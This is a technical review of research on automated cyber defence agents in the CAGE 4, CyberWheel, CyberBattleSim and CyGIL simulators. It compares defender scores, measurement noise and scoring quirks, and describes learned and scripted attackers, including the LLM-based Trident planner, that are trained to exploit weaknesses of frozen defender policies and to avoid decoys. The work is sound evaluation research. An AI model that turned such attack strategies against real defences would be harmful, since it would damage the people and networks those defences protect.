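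Simulated users work on every machine. Blue loses points when these users can't work, when they can't reach a service, when they use a compromised one, and when red disrupts the operational service. A blue agent may therefore lose points by blocking traffic or taking a machine offline. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but in the second and third phases of an episode, one of the deployed networks carries out a mission, and blue loses 10 points for a failed piece of work or a disruption in that network's operational zone. Users also cause false alerts and occasionally let red in by opening a phishing email.

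Actions take time, unlike in CAGE 2. A restore takes five steps, a remove three, and an analysis or a decoy two. Red has to choose between a quick scan, which takes one step and raises an alert 75% of the time, and a quiet scan, which takes three steps and raises an alert 25% of the time.

The stock attacker is a finite-state machine. For each host it has found, it records its progress (found, scanned, limited access or full control) and whether it has searched that host's subnet. It then picks one of these hosts at random and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities for that state. For example, if it has full control of a host but has not searched the subnet, it is equally likely to look for more hosts or do damage. Blue can change a host's state by cleaning it, but it cannot change the table. The official score is the average over 100 episodes against this attacker.

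### The two reference defenders

The winning entry scored −113.81, but none of the top four teams released code or a trained network. Later researchers have therefore mostly compared their work with two defenders they can run.

One is KEEP, which came fifth with −193.68. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes its design. KEEP receives a graph, with machines as nodes and the connections between them as edges, instead of the fixed list of numbers that made CAGE 2 defenders so sensitive to swapped machines. A graph neural network summarises each machine from its own features and those of its neighbours, and a second network, the same for every machine, scores the possible actions on it. The design doesn't depend on the order or number of machines, so it can handle CAGE 4's random layouts. King and colleagues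 tested this in CAGE 2 by shuffling the whole list of machines. The scores of the two order-independent versions changed by less than 2%, while a version that relied on a fixed order fell to −1,950.72, about the same as random actions. For CAGE 4 they trained five copies separately, one for each blue agent.

The other, and the stronger of the two reference defenders, is H-MARL Expert, with a score of −129.53. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) presented it after the competition. The defender is partly scripted. A hand-written rule checks for signs of compromise, such as a malicious file. If there are any, a learned recovery policy chooses which machine to clean and how; otherwise a learned investigation policy chooses where to look. Because the simulator reports each alert only once, the defender stores alerts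 until it has dealt with them. A variant called H-MARL Meta, which learns the top-level rule as well, scored lower, at −181.62.

### What the designers tested

Singh and colleagues wrote three variants of the stock attacker. Stealthy Red always uses the quiet scan, Aggressive Red always uses the quick scan, and Impact Red concentrates on disrupting the operational service.

| Defender | Stock | Stealthy | Aggressive | Impact |
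|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −99.54 | −118.16 | −173.17 |
| H-MARL Meta | −181.62 | −184.76 | −207.66 | −278.78 |
| Single learned policy per agent | −179.80 | −165.80 | −227.93 | −247.15 |

Stealthy Red was the easiest opponent for H-MARL Expert. Singh and colleagues explain that the quiet scan takes so long that red launches fewer exploits.

Each score in the table probably comes from a defender trained against the attacker it faced, which would mean the scores don't show how the defenders cope with a held-out opponent, one they never met in training. Singh and colleagues compare H-MARL Meta with a version whose parts they had trained against Aggressive Red and then briefly retrained against each new attacker, and they describe the alternative as training from scratch. In the retraining experiments, the investigation policy learned a different strategy for each attacker,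 because each one produces a different pattern of alerts. The recovery policy could be reused almost unchanged, since a malicious file looks the same whichever attacker put it there.

King and colleagues tested altered attackers in CAGE 2, but their main results include no such test in CAGE 4. They made "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander that do nothing on half of their turns. Against these, the loss of the winning CAGE 2 defender, from Cardiff, rose about twentyfold in the worst case. They attribute this to its controller, which misclassified the sleepy Meander as B-line and selected the wrong specialist. Their own defender's loss halved against the sleepy B-line and stayed about the same or fell slightly against the sleepy Meander. That defender used a fixed order of machines, unlike the kind they entered in CAGE 4.

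This kind of test is easy to interpret because an attacker that merely wastes half its turns should not increase a competent defender's losses. Any large extra loss must therefore come from how the defender was trained or built. The same inference would not hold for a harsher attacker.

### The same defenders against a harsher script

Rice and colleagues ran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert without further training. They ran 100 episodes per condition and used the same 100 environment seeds, which fix the random layout, each time so they could compare scores episode by episode. They first checked that they could reproduce the published scores. Over four runs, KEEP averaged −191.34 (95% interval −202.61 to −180.07) against the published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34 (−140.61 to −122.08) against −129.53. The comparisons below use one run of each as the baseline,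 −187.32 for KEEP and −136.43 for H-MARL Expert.

They then hand-wrote an attacker called Wrecker, which has the same states and actions as the stock attacker and neither learns nor reacts to the defender. Its table of probabilities makes it gain full control of a machine sooner, and it then spends nearly all its turns on the two actions that do direct damage. It also favours machines it already controls when choosing its next target, whereas the stock attacker chooses at random. Against Wrecker, KEEP scored −1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert −842.76.

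KEEP also faced five intermediate scripts, all with Wrecker's table. One chose its targets at random, and the other four steered progressively larger shares of red's choices towards machines red already controlled.

| Attacker | Share of choices steered to controlled machines | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | random choice | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Wrecker's table only | random choice | −316.62 | not run |
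| Intermediate | 4% | −325.11 | not run |
| Intermediate | 16% | −539.17 | not run |
| Intermediate | 32% | −773.08 | not run |
| Intermediate | 48% | −928.16 | not run |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

The new table accounts for 129 of the 928 points that Wrecker adds to KEEP's loss. The other 799 come from sending red back to machines it holds, which adds about 13 points for each percentage point between 4% and 64%. KEEP's loss therefore grows gradually, without the sudden collapse that Cardiff's defence suffered when its controller picked the wrong specialist.

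KEEP is not weak against every unfamiliar script. Rice and colleagues also ran it against eight rule-based attackers from Trident, a framework for attacking frozen defenders (covered in the next section). KEEP scored between −98.52 and −165.87 against seven of them, better than against the stock attacker, and slightly worse against the eighth (−205.66). These results are consistent with KEEP having some general skill, but the Trident attackers may simply be weaker.

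### How much of the loss was avoidable

A fall in score has two parts. Let $\sigma$ be the stock script, $\sigma'$ the changed one, and $v_{\max}(\sigma)$ the score of the best possible defender against $\sigma$. The avoidable loss of a defender β is $g(\beta,\sigma) = v_{\max}(\sigma) - v(\beta,\sigma)$, so

$$v(\beta,\sigma) - v(\beta,\sigma') = \big[v_{\max}(\sigma) - v_{\max}(\sigma')\big] + \big[g(\beta,\sigma') - g(\beta,\sigma)\big].$$

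The first bracket is what the harsher script costs even the best defender. Only the second can be a sign of overfitting.

Nobody knows $v_{\max}$, but Rice and colleagues built a defender whose score is a useful reference point. It reads the true state of the network, which real defenders cannot do, and restores any compromised machine, at most once every 30 steps. It scored −274.88 against Wrecker. They don't present this as the best possible score, since a defender with the same information could also remove intruders and block traffic.

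If "best possible" includes defenders that know the true state, these scores set a lower limit on the second bracket. KEEP's avoidable loss is at least 1,115.65 − 274.88, or about 841 points, against Wrecker, and at most 187 against the stock script, because no score is above zero. So at least 653 of the 928 points, or 70%, are extra avoidable loss. The same calculation for H-MARL Expert gives at least 431 of 706 points, or 61%, so Wrecker's harshness alone can't explain either drop.

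The supervisory rule's results support the same conclusion. This rule also reads the true state, but it leaves the learned defender in charge except to order a restore when a machine is compromised, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same blue agent. It improved KEEP's score against Wrecker to −490.72 and H-MARL Expert's to −427.96, recovering 67% and 59% of the loss that Wrecker had added. Against the stock attacker, it gained KEEP only 12.5 points and H-MARL Expert 3.3, and the second gain is within the noise.

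Much of the gap, however, appears to be due to what the defenders can't observe, so losses that are avoidable with perfect information may not be avoidable in practice. Against Wrecker, KEEP ran about 74 restores per episode, almost exactly as many as the perfect-information defender, but lost four times as many points. The difference was in which machines it restored and when. Even against the stock attacker, only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were on a machine that red occupied.

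Rice and colleagues also tried a version of the supervisory rule based on the defenders' own alerts. With 77 orders per episode, a rule that read the true state gained KEEP 241 points against Wrecker, while the alert-based rule gained 35, less than the difference they saw between identical runs. The comparison is rough because the simulator discards orders to agents that are still busy, including most of the 77 orders in the true-state version. But the alerts are clearly poor evidence, since red was present on a flagged machine 28% of the time, compared with 20% for all the machines that blue defends.

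The most direct test for overfitting would be to train the same kind of defender against Wrecker and measure how much it recovers. Rice and colleagues came close to this by training the released KEEP further against Wrecker. The average gains in three runs with different random seeds were 72, 109 and 26 points, the largest of which is only about 12% of the added loss. When they repeated this with the 32% script, two of the three runs ended up worse than the original. If KEEP's main problem were overfitting to the stock attacker, training against the new one should have helped more. However, the training may have been inadequate, since KEEP's released training program learns from only five of every 25 episodes it generates.

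The sixfold loss shows that the stock benchmark is a poor guide to how a defender will do against a more damaging attacker, but it isn't clean evidence of overfitting, and Rice and colleagues don't claim that it is. They chose Wrecker because they were studying human supervision and needed an attacker against which a supervisor could make a difference. All of these results come from one recent preprint, with two defenders in one simulator, although the code and recorded episodes are public.

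### Why one score is a noisy measurement

KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities its policy assigns. The official evaluation fixes the seed for the network but not for these draws, so running the same defender twice on the same 100 layouts gives two different scores.

Rice and colleagues separated the two sources of variation by running KEEP four times on the same layouts. Scores for the same layout had a standard deviation of 59.39 points from one run to the next, while the underlying difference between layouts had a standard deviation of 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws is

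$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%.$$

The interval around this figure is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes with extreme outcomes contribute a lot. The share includes how red and the users react after KEEP acts differently.

The standard error of a 100-episode average is about 6.3 points against the stock attacker and 32.4 against Wrecker. This is far too small to explain the loss against Wrecker. If anything, the baseline runs scored better than usual, since over six runs KEEP averaged −1,143 against Wrecker and H-MARL Expert averaged −883. Chance could explain smaller differences, however. Identical runs of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the CAGE 4 leaderboard.

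The same problem limits another test of changed attackers. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) compared language-model defenders with a retrained KEEP against five attackers, but Rice and colleagues note that it used only two episodes. If the retrained KEEP's scores varied as much as the released one's, the standard error of each average would be about 45 points.

Scores also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues fixed some faults in KEEP's training program and trained it from scratch with three seeds, which averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Only the last matched the released version. A researcher who retrains KEEP as a baseline could therefore beat it by a hundred points just because of the seed. How the policy chooses its actions matters even more. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −552.22 when it always took its most probable action instead of drawing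 at random, and researchers usually don't report which method they used for their published scores.

### The charge for restoring

The simulator also deducts one point from the blue team for every restore it orders, as CAGE 2 did. The reward tables in the CAGE 4 rules omit this penalty, though Singh and colleagues mention that restoring carries one. Against the stock attacker, it accounts for 77 points of KEEP's loss per episode, or 41.4%, and 37 points of H-MARL Expert's, or 27.3%. H-MARL Expert leads KEEP by 50.89 points, but 40.3 of those come from ordering fewer restores, so the gap in scores overstates how much better it is at keeping red out.

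Against Wrecker the charge is only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's, so it explains almost none of the drop.

Blue also loses points for restores that never happen. An agent that is still carrying out one action can't start another, and the simulator discards the new order without an error message but still applies its penalty. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before giving an order. When Rice and colleagues switched off these checks, KEEP lost another 99.58 points and H-MARL Expert another 145.98, even though H-MARL Expert's agents carried out exactly the same actions. The blue observations documented in the CAGE 4 rules don't include whether an agent is busy, so a defender that relies on them has to track this itself.

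Both problems affect comparisons between papers. Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results and found none that fully identified the trained network, the random seeds and spread of scores, the scoring method and the attacker. The ACDZero paper compares the −150.03 scored by its tree-search defender with KEEP's leaderboard score of −193.68, but neither score comes with a count of restores. Another team reported −146.2 for a hierarchical defender called HC-MARL and separately listed more than 227 restores per episode. At one point each, the penalties for those restores alone would exceed the defender's whole reported loss. Either the score leaves out the penalty or it comes from runs with far fewer restores, and Rice and colleagues had not asked the team which.

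## Attackers trained against frozen defenders: Trident

Wrecker was written by hand, and both CAGE 4 defenders faced the same version of it. An attacker trained against one defender can look for that defender's weaknesses. Masukawa and colleagues published Trident, a system for training such attackers, in August 2026. They froze four CAGE 4 defenders and one from a second simulator, CyberWheel, and trained a separate attacker against each.

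### The training loop

A learned attacker usually picks one action at a time. Running a language model at each of an episode's 500 steps would cost too much, so Trident's model proposes a strategy for the whole episode at once. A round of training has five steps:

1. A summariser condenses the log of an earlier attack on a trained defender. It keeps the important events, such as successful break-ins, and a random sample of the rest.
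2. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. A second language model turns the strategy into a policy that the simulator can run.
4. The simulator plays this policy against the frozen defender and returns a score.
5. The training algorithm uses the score to update the planner. The other models never change.

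The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares several strategies that the planner proposed from the same summary. Let $\bar r$ be the average score in that group and $s$ the standard deviation. A strategy that scores $r_i$ then has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

The update makes strategies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The planner makes one decision per episode and gets one score, so the algorithm doesn't have to determine which of 500 actions led to the reward.

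The logs come from nearly 14,000 episodes. The attackers in the CAGE 4 episodes were the stock script, ten hand-written variants of it, and an attacker that acted at random. The planner sees only what an attacker could observe, and it loses points if its strategy tries to read hidden information, such as which machines are decoys.

Trident creates its attackers by modifying existing ones. In CAGE 4, it can change the stock script's probability table, its priorities among machines and how it interprets observations, while the rest of the script still carries out the individual actions. In CyberWheel, it changes only how the attacker chooses its next target. The resulting opponent is learned, but during an episode it follows fixed rules like any script. Some of those rules can be conditional, such as giving up on a machine after repeated failures.

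Trident rewards the planner for milestones in the attack, such as raised privileges and disrupted services, and deducts points for failed or invalid actions. Because this reward is not blue's loss, Trident does not strictly train a best response, which would minimise blue's score. The reward is a close substitute in CAGE 4, where the correlation between the attacker's reward and the defender's score was between −0.87 and −0.94. In CyberWheel the correlation was −0.73.

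### CyberWheel and its decoys

CyberWheel is an open simulator from Oesch's group whose attack steps correspond to techniques in the MITRE catalogue. It can simulate more than 100,000 machines, but Masukawa and colleagues used 15: five outward-facing workstations, five internal workstations and five servers. A single blue agent, trained with PPO against a scripted attacker, defends them for 100 steps. The stock attacker takes every machine through the same sequence of stages and visits the servers in the order it found them.

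Blue earns points when red attacks a decoy, so a CyberWheel score can be far above zero. In the default scenario, red also earns points for hitting a decoy, so the game is not zero-sum. When Masukawa and colleagues trained an attacker without a penalty for hitting decoys, it learned to hit them repeatedly, which raised both its own reward and the defender's. After they added a penalty, the attacker learned to abandon suspicious machines, and the defender's score fell.

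### The scores

The four CAGE 4 defenders were KEEP, two versions of H-MARL, and a defender called MARL, in which each blue agent learned its own policy from its own observations. Masukawa and colleagues label the H-MARL versions HMARL3 and HMARL4 without explaining the labels. HMARL3's score against the stock script, −132.63, matches H-MARL Expert's published score. HMARL4 may be H-MARL Meta, but its loss against the stock script was about five times the loss Singh and colleagues reported for Meta.

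The table gives blue's average score over three runs, with 500 episodes per run in CAGE 4 and 188 in CyberWheel. A lower score means the attacker did more damage. "Untrained" means the model got the same kind of summary but no training on the task.

| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | HMARL4 | MARL | CyberWheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
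| GPT-4o, untrained | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| 7-billion model, untrained | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| The same, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| 7-billion model, trained | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

The trained model did the most damage to each of the four CAGE 4 defenders. KEEP's loss grew tenfold, and the four defenders' losses rose by an average of 628%.

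The untrained 7-billion-parameter model did more damage than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Masukawa and colleagues think this is because they developed the prompts around the smaller model. The untrained models' scores therefore depend on the prompts as well as the models, and the claim that a small trained model beats "frontier-scale" ones is based only on GPT-4o, using prompts written for a different model.

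The effect of training varied widely between defenders. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model already caused 65% of the extra loss that the trained version caused against H-MARL Expert and 58% against HMARL4, but only 16% against KEEP and 17% against MARL. The comparison slightly favours the untrained models because their averages leave out strategies that failed to run.

### What the percentages depend on

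The 628% is an average of four percentages, each of which divides the extra loss by the loss against the stock script. With $\sigma$ for the stock script and $\rho$ for the attacker under test,

$$\Delta = \frac{v(\beta,\sigma) - v(\beta,\rho)}{|v(\beta,\sigma)|}.$$

A hundred extra points of loss is a 75% increase for H-MARL Expert but 11% for HMARL4, because HMARL4 was already losing so much. HMARL4 therefore looks like the most robust of the four defenders, with an increase of 138%, although it had the worst score against both the stock script and the trained attacker. Adding up the four defenders' losses before taking the percentage gives an increase of 376% instead of the headline 628%. That is still severe, but the headline figure is so high largely because the better defenders had small losses to begin with.

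The raw scores, unlike the percentages, show that the four defenders rank in the same order against the trained attacker as against the stock script: H-MARL Expert, MARL, KEEP, HMARL4. The stock benchmark badly underestimated how much each could lose, but at least for these four, it was not misleading about which was better.

In CyberWheel the reported loss is 99% of the defender's score, which falls from 4,575 to 36. The percentage means even less here, because scores can go below zero and blue's points come largely from decoys. An attacker that stopped hitting decoys would remove most of those points without doing any more harm to the real servers, and an attacker that did nothing would presumably have the same effect. The drop shows that the defender's decoys stopped working against this opponent, but judging the damage would require a count of the servers that red disrupted.

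### The plain learned attacker

Masukawa and colleagues also trained a more conventional red agent against each frozen defender, using PPO and choosing one action at a time. These agents raised the CAGE 4 losses by only 36% on average, or 71% with HMARL4 left out. Against HMARL4, the trained agent did two thirds less damage than the stock script. Summed over all four defenders, the trained agents did about 20% less damage than the script.

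A true best response would do at least as well as the script, provided the attacker can represent the script's behaviour. The PPO attacker kept the script's record of each machine's state and replaced only the choice of machine and action, so it should have been able to closely imitate the script. Its result against HMARL4 is therefore better evidence about its training than about the defender.

This attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps, more than three times the 1.2 million that the planner used in CAGE 4. Masukawa and colleagues take this as evidence that a lack of experience did not cause its weakness. The defender's training budget makes that less convincing. They report training KEEP for 500,000 episodes of 500 steps, or 250 million steps, which is more than 60 times the attacker's budget. The planner could manage with less training because it started with a language model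 that already contained a good deal of information about networks, written descriptions of the available actions, and a working attack script.

The design of the PPO attacker may also have held it back. When it chose an action that was impossible on a given machine, it did nothing for that step and received a small penalty, whereas many implementations rule out such actions in advance. Rice and colleagues describe another possible handicap, though they have not measured its effect on attackers. Any order given to a red or blue agent while it is busy is lost. The stock script avoids this by checking whether the agent is busy and waiting, but a learning attacker without that check would be trained partly on moves that never happened. Trident's edited scripts should keep the check, since the edits don't touch that part of the stock script, but Masukawa and colleagues don't say whether the PPO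 attacker had it.

In CyberWheel, the PPO attacker did as well as the trained language model, and nominally slightly better (−66 against 36). With 15 machines and a single defender, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to eliminate the defender's entire score. The language model therefore had an advantage in only one of the two simulators.

*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) reports a similar reversal. It tests two types of attacker, one that uses reinforcement learning to plan and act and one that uses language models for both, against expert defenders in CAGE 4 and in CyberWheel networks of two sizes. Which type caused more disruption depended on the simulator, and the two types tended to get stuck at different stages of an attack. Rice and colleagues note that the paper gives no measure of spread and does not identify the H-MARL defender it used, though they credit it with stating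 clearly how it scored the attacks. The result supports the cautious reading of Trident's table, that a ranking of learned attackers from one simulator may not hold in another.

### How much of the damage needs no learning

Rice and colleagues wrote Wrecker in the format that Trident's planner uses for its strategies. The planner could therefore, in effect, have produced Wrecker, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much the learning added.

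Against H-MARL Expert, the trained attacker did not do measurably more damage than Wrecker, a hand-written script. The trained attacker brought the defender's score down to −850, and Wrecker brought it down to −843. In five of the six runs that Rice and colleagues made with Wrecker, the script did slightly more damage than the trained attacker's average.

The trained attacker added 1,881 points to KEEP's loss, compared with 928 for Wrecker, so about half of the damage needed no learning. The other 950 points or so are far more than chance variation between runs could explain.

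These comparisons are rough, especially for KEEP. Rice and colleagues tested the released KEEP, while Masukawa and colleagues trained their own copy. The copy scored about the same as the original against the stock script (−202 versus −191), but the two could still perform differently under a stronger attack. Rice and colleagues also found that the KEEP network stored with Trident's code is larger than the one described in the paper and has different training settings, and the code doesn't show whether that network produced the published scores. The H-MARL comparison is more reliable because Masukawa and colleagues state that they used the released weights, and the files stored with their code are identical to the released ones. The two teams also used different random layouts and different numbers of episodes, which should matter much less.

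Wrecker is not a sound measure of what someone could have written without Trident, because the person who wrote it may have seen what the planner had found. Masukawa and colleagues published an example of a learned strategy that favours machines where red already has a foothold, most of all those it fully controls. Wrecker uses the same idea, and steering red back to machines it held accounted for most of the damage Wrecker did to KEEP.

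Neither team tried a simple numerical search, without a language model, over the probabilities and priorities in the stock script. One hand-picked setting matched the trained planner against one defender, so such a search might do much of the damage the planner did to the others. Without that comparison, one can't tell how much of Trident's success comes from the language model's grasp of strategy and how much from the choice of search space.

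### What the losses show about the defenders

Trident's scores are upper bounds on the frozen defenders' worst-case scores, and the tightest bound for each defender is the lowest score anyone has measured. For the KEEP defender that Masukawa and colleagues trained, that score is −2,084. The true worst case may be lower, because the planner could only edit the stock script, had to give all the red agents the same rules, and was not rewarded directly for blue's losses.

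H-MARL Expert's lowest score comes from a side experiment rather than the main results. Masukawa and colleagues trained three attackers without letting the second language model correct faulty policies, and the defender scored −646, −1,358 and −741 against them. They regard the middle result as an outlier that makes the attackers' average look better than it is. That is sensible for judging how reliable the training method is, but one reproducible attacker that brings the defender to −1,358 is enough to show how badly it can be beaten.

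Exploitability can't be calculated from these scores because the value of the game is unknown. Trident's attackers also have no reference like the perfect-information defender that Rice and colleagues built for Wrecker, so it is unclear how much of the 1,881 points that the trained attacker added to KEEP's loss was unavoidable even for an excellent defender. KEEP did provide some defense, since a defender that does nothing scores −6,593 against the stock script and would presumably score worse against the trained attacker.

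Masukawa and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. They argue that defenders trained only against scripts learn the scripts' behavior and develop blind spots, which the trained attacker then finds. This is plausible and fits the evidence from CAGE 2, but their experiments don't test it. They trained a separate attacker for each defender, although their summary of the results refers to "a single trainable 7B planner", which could suggest one attacker that beats every defender. They give no scores for an attacker trained against one defender and then run against another.

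That missing test would help separate the two explanations. If the attacker trained on KEEP did just as much damage to MARL, it would mainly be a harsher attacker in general, whereas much less damage would mean it had found a weakness specific to KEEP. The H-MARL Expert result points towards general harshness, because Wrecker did as much damage without being tuned to any defender.

The defenders also could not adapt to the attackers. Masukawa and colleagues suggest a loop in which stronger attackers lead to stronger defenders, but they leave it for future work. The closest evidence in CAGE 4 is discouraging, because further training against Wrecker recovered at most about 12% of the loss that Wrecker had added to KEEP. Retraining against a Trident attacker would be harder to interpret, because it would take a new dedicated opponent to tell whether the defender had become more robust or had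 only learned to counter the old one.

### Language models on both sides

Some research uses language models as both attacker and defender without training either against the other. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), language-model attackers succeeded in 41–100% of cases in practice networks with no active defence, and in 0–55% once language-model defenders were added. The experiment varied whether a defender was present, so it shows the effect of adding one, but not whether training against an opponent makes either side stronger.

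Joint training, in which attacker and defender both learn, is better established for teaching language models to resist attempts to elicit harmful text. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, uses the same algorithm as Trident to train one language model as the attacker and another as the defender.

The nearest example for computer networks is a student course project. It trained an attacker and a defender, each with 9 billion parameters, against each other on four deliberately vulnerable machines, where both issued real commands. The trained attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the same model without this training, and once gained full control of a machine. The defender's clearest improvement was more basic. The share of its commands that ran properly rose from 51% to 76%.

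This evidence is weak because it comes from one short training run per configuration and hasn't had the scrutiny a published study would get. It suggests that joint training can work outside a simulator, but the students compared their agents only with an untrained model. To find out whether a learning opponent helped, they would also have needed to compare them with an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

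## CyberBattleSim: attackers trained against static defences, then against a learning defender

Masukawa and colleagues trained their attackers against defenders that had already learned to defend. In older work, the attacker (red) trains in a network with no defender or a scripted one. Much of this work uses CyberBattleSim, a simulator that Microsoft released in April 2021. A Canadian team later added a defender (blue) that learns, so researchers can compare the two arrangements in the same network.

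### The simulator and its scripted defender

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) describes the network as a graph. Each node is something red can take over, usually a machine, and has a value and a set of planted weaknesses. Red starts with one node and tries to spread, without seeing the whole graph in advance. It can attack a node it holds or another it has found, or use login details it has collected to connect to a node. A successful attack may reveal more nodes, leak login details or give red control. Red earns the value of each node it takes. Each weakness consists only of a condition, a probability of success and an outcome, so no real exploit runs in the simulator.

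In the original release only red could learn. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) notes that there was no interface through which a defending agent could act. Microsoft instead built a scripted defender into the simulator. C-CyberBattleSim's *Static Defenders*, the documentation of a later version that adapted this script, gives its steps:

1. After every $f$ red actions, the defender picks up to $c$ nodes at random.
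2. If red is on one of them, the defender detects it with probability $p$.
3. The defender reimages that node, meaning that it wipes and reinstalls it. The node is offline for a fixed number of steps.
4. The node comes back clean, unless red had prepared a way to return.

In a network of $N$ nodes, each scan therefore cleans a given node that red holds with probability $cp/N$, and red keeps the node for an average of

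$$\frac{fN}{cp}$$

steps. Suppose, to take invented settings, that the defender scans two of ten nodes every ten steps and detects red half the time. Red then keeps a node for about 100 steps. None of the four quantities depends on how red behaves. A red agent that fails a hundred exploits is no likelier to lose a node than one that succeeds at the first attempt. The later version does let red prepare a node so that the defender won't reimage it, but even there a noisy attack doesn't bring the next scan forward.

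The documentation also warns that a scripted defender makes the environment non-Markovian, so standard algorithms may not converge. This is because, as with scripted attackers that have a memory, the script tracks something the learning agent may not observe, in this case the time until the next scan.

### What an attacker learns when nothing reacts

Training without a defender teaches the attacker a best response to an opponent that does nothing. In Microsoft's small example network, the best attack takes about 20 actions, and a person playing for the first time needs about 50. Because the network never changes, a person or a learning agent can memorise the right sequence by replaying it. Microsoft acknowledges that hiding part of the network from the attacker doesn't prevent this.

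The red agent also does not learn to be discreet, because erratic behaviour in the simulator only loses it time. Microsoft shows a run in which an agent chose its actions at random for about 500 steps, and many of its attempts failed because of firewall rules or wrong login details. Microsoft remarks that such behaviour should quickly raise alarms in a real network.

Microsoft checked for memorised routes by training an agent on one network and testing it on another with the same structure but a different size. The agent could not rely on node numbers, so it had to use properties such as the software on a machine. An agent trained on a network of size 4 did well on one of size 10, and vice versa. The test was mild because the structure that made the route work stayed the same.

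### Decoys as a static defence

Decoys give red something to lose by careless exploration. Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley (2021), in *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense*, added them to ToyCTF, an example network in which red has to pass through nine nodes after its starting point. They tested three forms of deception:

- A decoy looks like a real node, but every attempt to connect to it fails.
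- A honeypot also looks real and lets red in, but contains only fake login details and links.
- A honeytoken is one of those fake login details.

Red lost 100 points the first time it connected to a decoy or a honeypot and 10 when it used a honeytoken. It earned 1,000 points for taking a real node and 5,000 for winning. There was no active defender, so an alert had no consequence beyond the penalty, which was at most a tenth of the reward for taking a real node.

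Walter and colleagues compared four attackers. One chose valid actions at random, and one followed a rule that used any new login details before doing anything else. The other two used Q-learning, one with a table of values and one with a neural network. The results table shows how often each attacker took over the whole real network when the decoys or honeypots stood early on its route. Walter and colleagues give one percentage per attacker, apparently an average over the different numbers of decoys or honeypots.

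| Attacker | Wins with decoys | Wins with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 59.1% | 18.9% |
| Neural-network Q-learning | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tabular Q-learning | 65.0% | 27.4% |
| Login details first | 0% | 0% |

Honeypots hindered the attackers more than decoys did, probably because each honeypot gives the attacker many more things to try. Placing either kind near the start of the route worked better than near the end. The effect of a single decoy depended on its position, and copies of the third and sixth nodes on the route affected the tabular learner and the rule-based attacker most.

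The learning attackers were weak, however. The neural network won no more often than an attacker choosing actions at random. Walter and colleagues explain that random choice is surprisingly effective because few actions are valid at any moment, and that deep Q-learning may not converge in such a small problem. The tabular learner had a discount factor of 0.015, so the 5,000-point bonus for winning counted for about one point when it was two actions further away, and this attacker could hardly plan ahead. Walter and colleagues present the results as a sanity check on the simulator, and some of the differences between attackers lie within the spread of the results.

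They did not take an attacker trained without decoys and test it with them, which would have shown how much red relied on every node being real. An attacker that trains with decoys in fixed positions can learn to avoid them, especially if it loses points as soon as it touches one. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) notes that a decoy's effect depends on whether the attacker avoids it, and cites evidence that attackers can recognise some honeypots by how the honeypots implement network protocols. Trident's attacker learned to avoid decoys in CyberWheel. Attackers can learn to get around fixed decoys as they can any other script, and some recent defenders instead learn where to place decoys in response to what red does.

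### Moving an attacker to a different network

*Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) also examines whether a learned attack still works when the network changes, but uses CyGIL instead of CyberBattleSim. CyGIL combines an emulated network of virtual machines with a simulator built from data recorded on that network. Red starts on one machine and has to gain control of the server that manages accounts for the whole network.

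Li and colleagues' first attacker observed a large table, with a row for each machine and a column for each kind of information, and which machines could reach each other. It coped with new network addresses because the table records whether the attacker knows an address, not the address itself. It failed when it discovered the machines in a different order, when the subnets changed, or when the number of machines or services changed. In many of these cases the route it had learned would still have worked, but the numbers it received no longer resembled those from training. Li and colleagues describe this failure but give no scores for it.

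Their second attacker observed much less. For each kind of information, it was told only whether red had any and whether the last action had found more. Li and colleagues trained it in the original network and ran it ten times in each of four altered ones. They

- scrambled the addresses;
- scrambled the machines' names and the order of discovery;
- added and removed machines;
- moved the machines on red's route to other subnets.

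Red completed the attack in all 40 runs, and its score fell below the maximum only when an action failed by chance and red had to repeat it.

All four changes left the machines red needed, their weaknesses and the connections between them unchanged, so the best sequence of actions was the same in every network. The experiment shows that this attacker could ignore irrelevant details, but not that it could find a new route.

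The second attacker also cannot choose its targets. Red picks only a type of action, and the attack tool launches it from every machine red controls against every target for which it has enough information. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for an attacker that expects to be stopped soon and wants to do as much damage as possible first. This approach is also very noisy, and their tests included no blue agent that could react to the noise. They were still developing a quieter version that selects a single target, and had not settled how much detail it could observe and still transfer.

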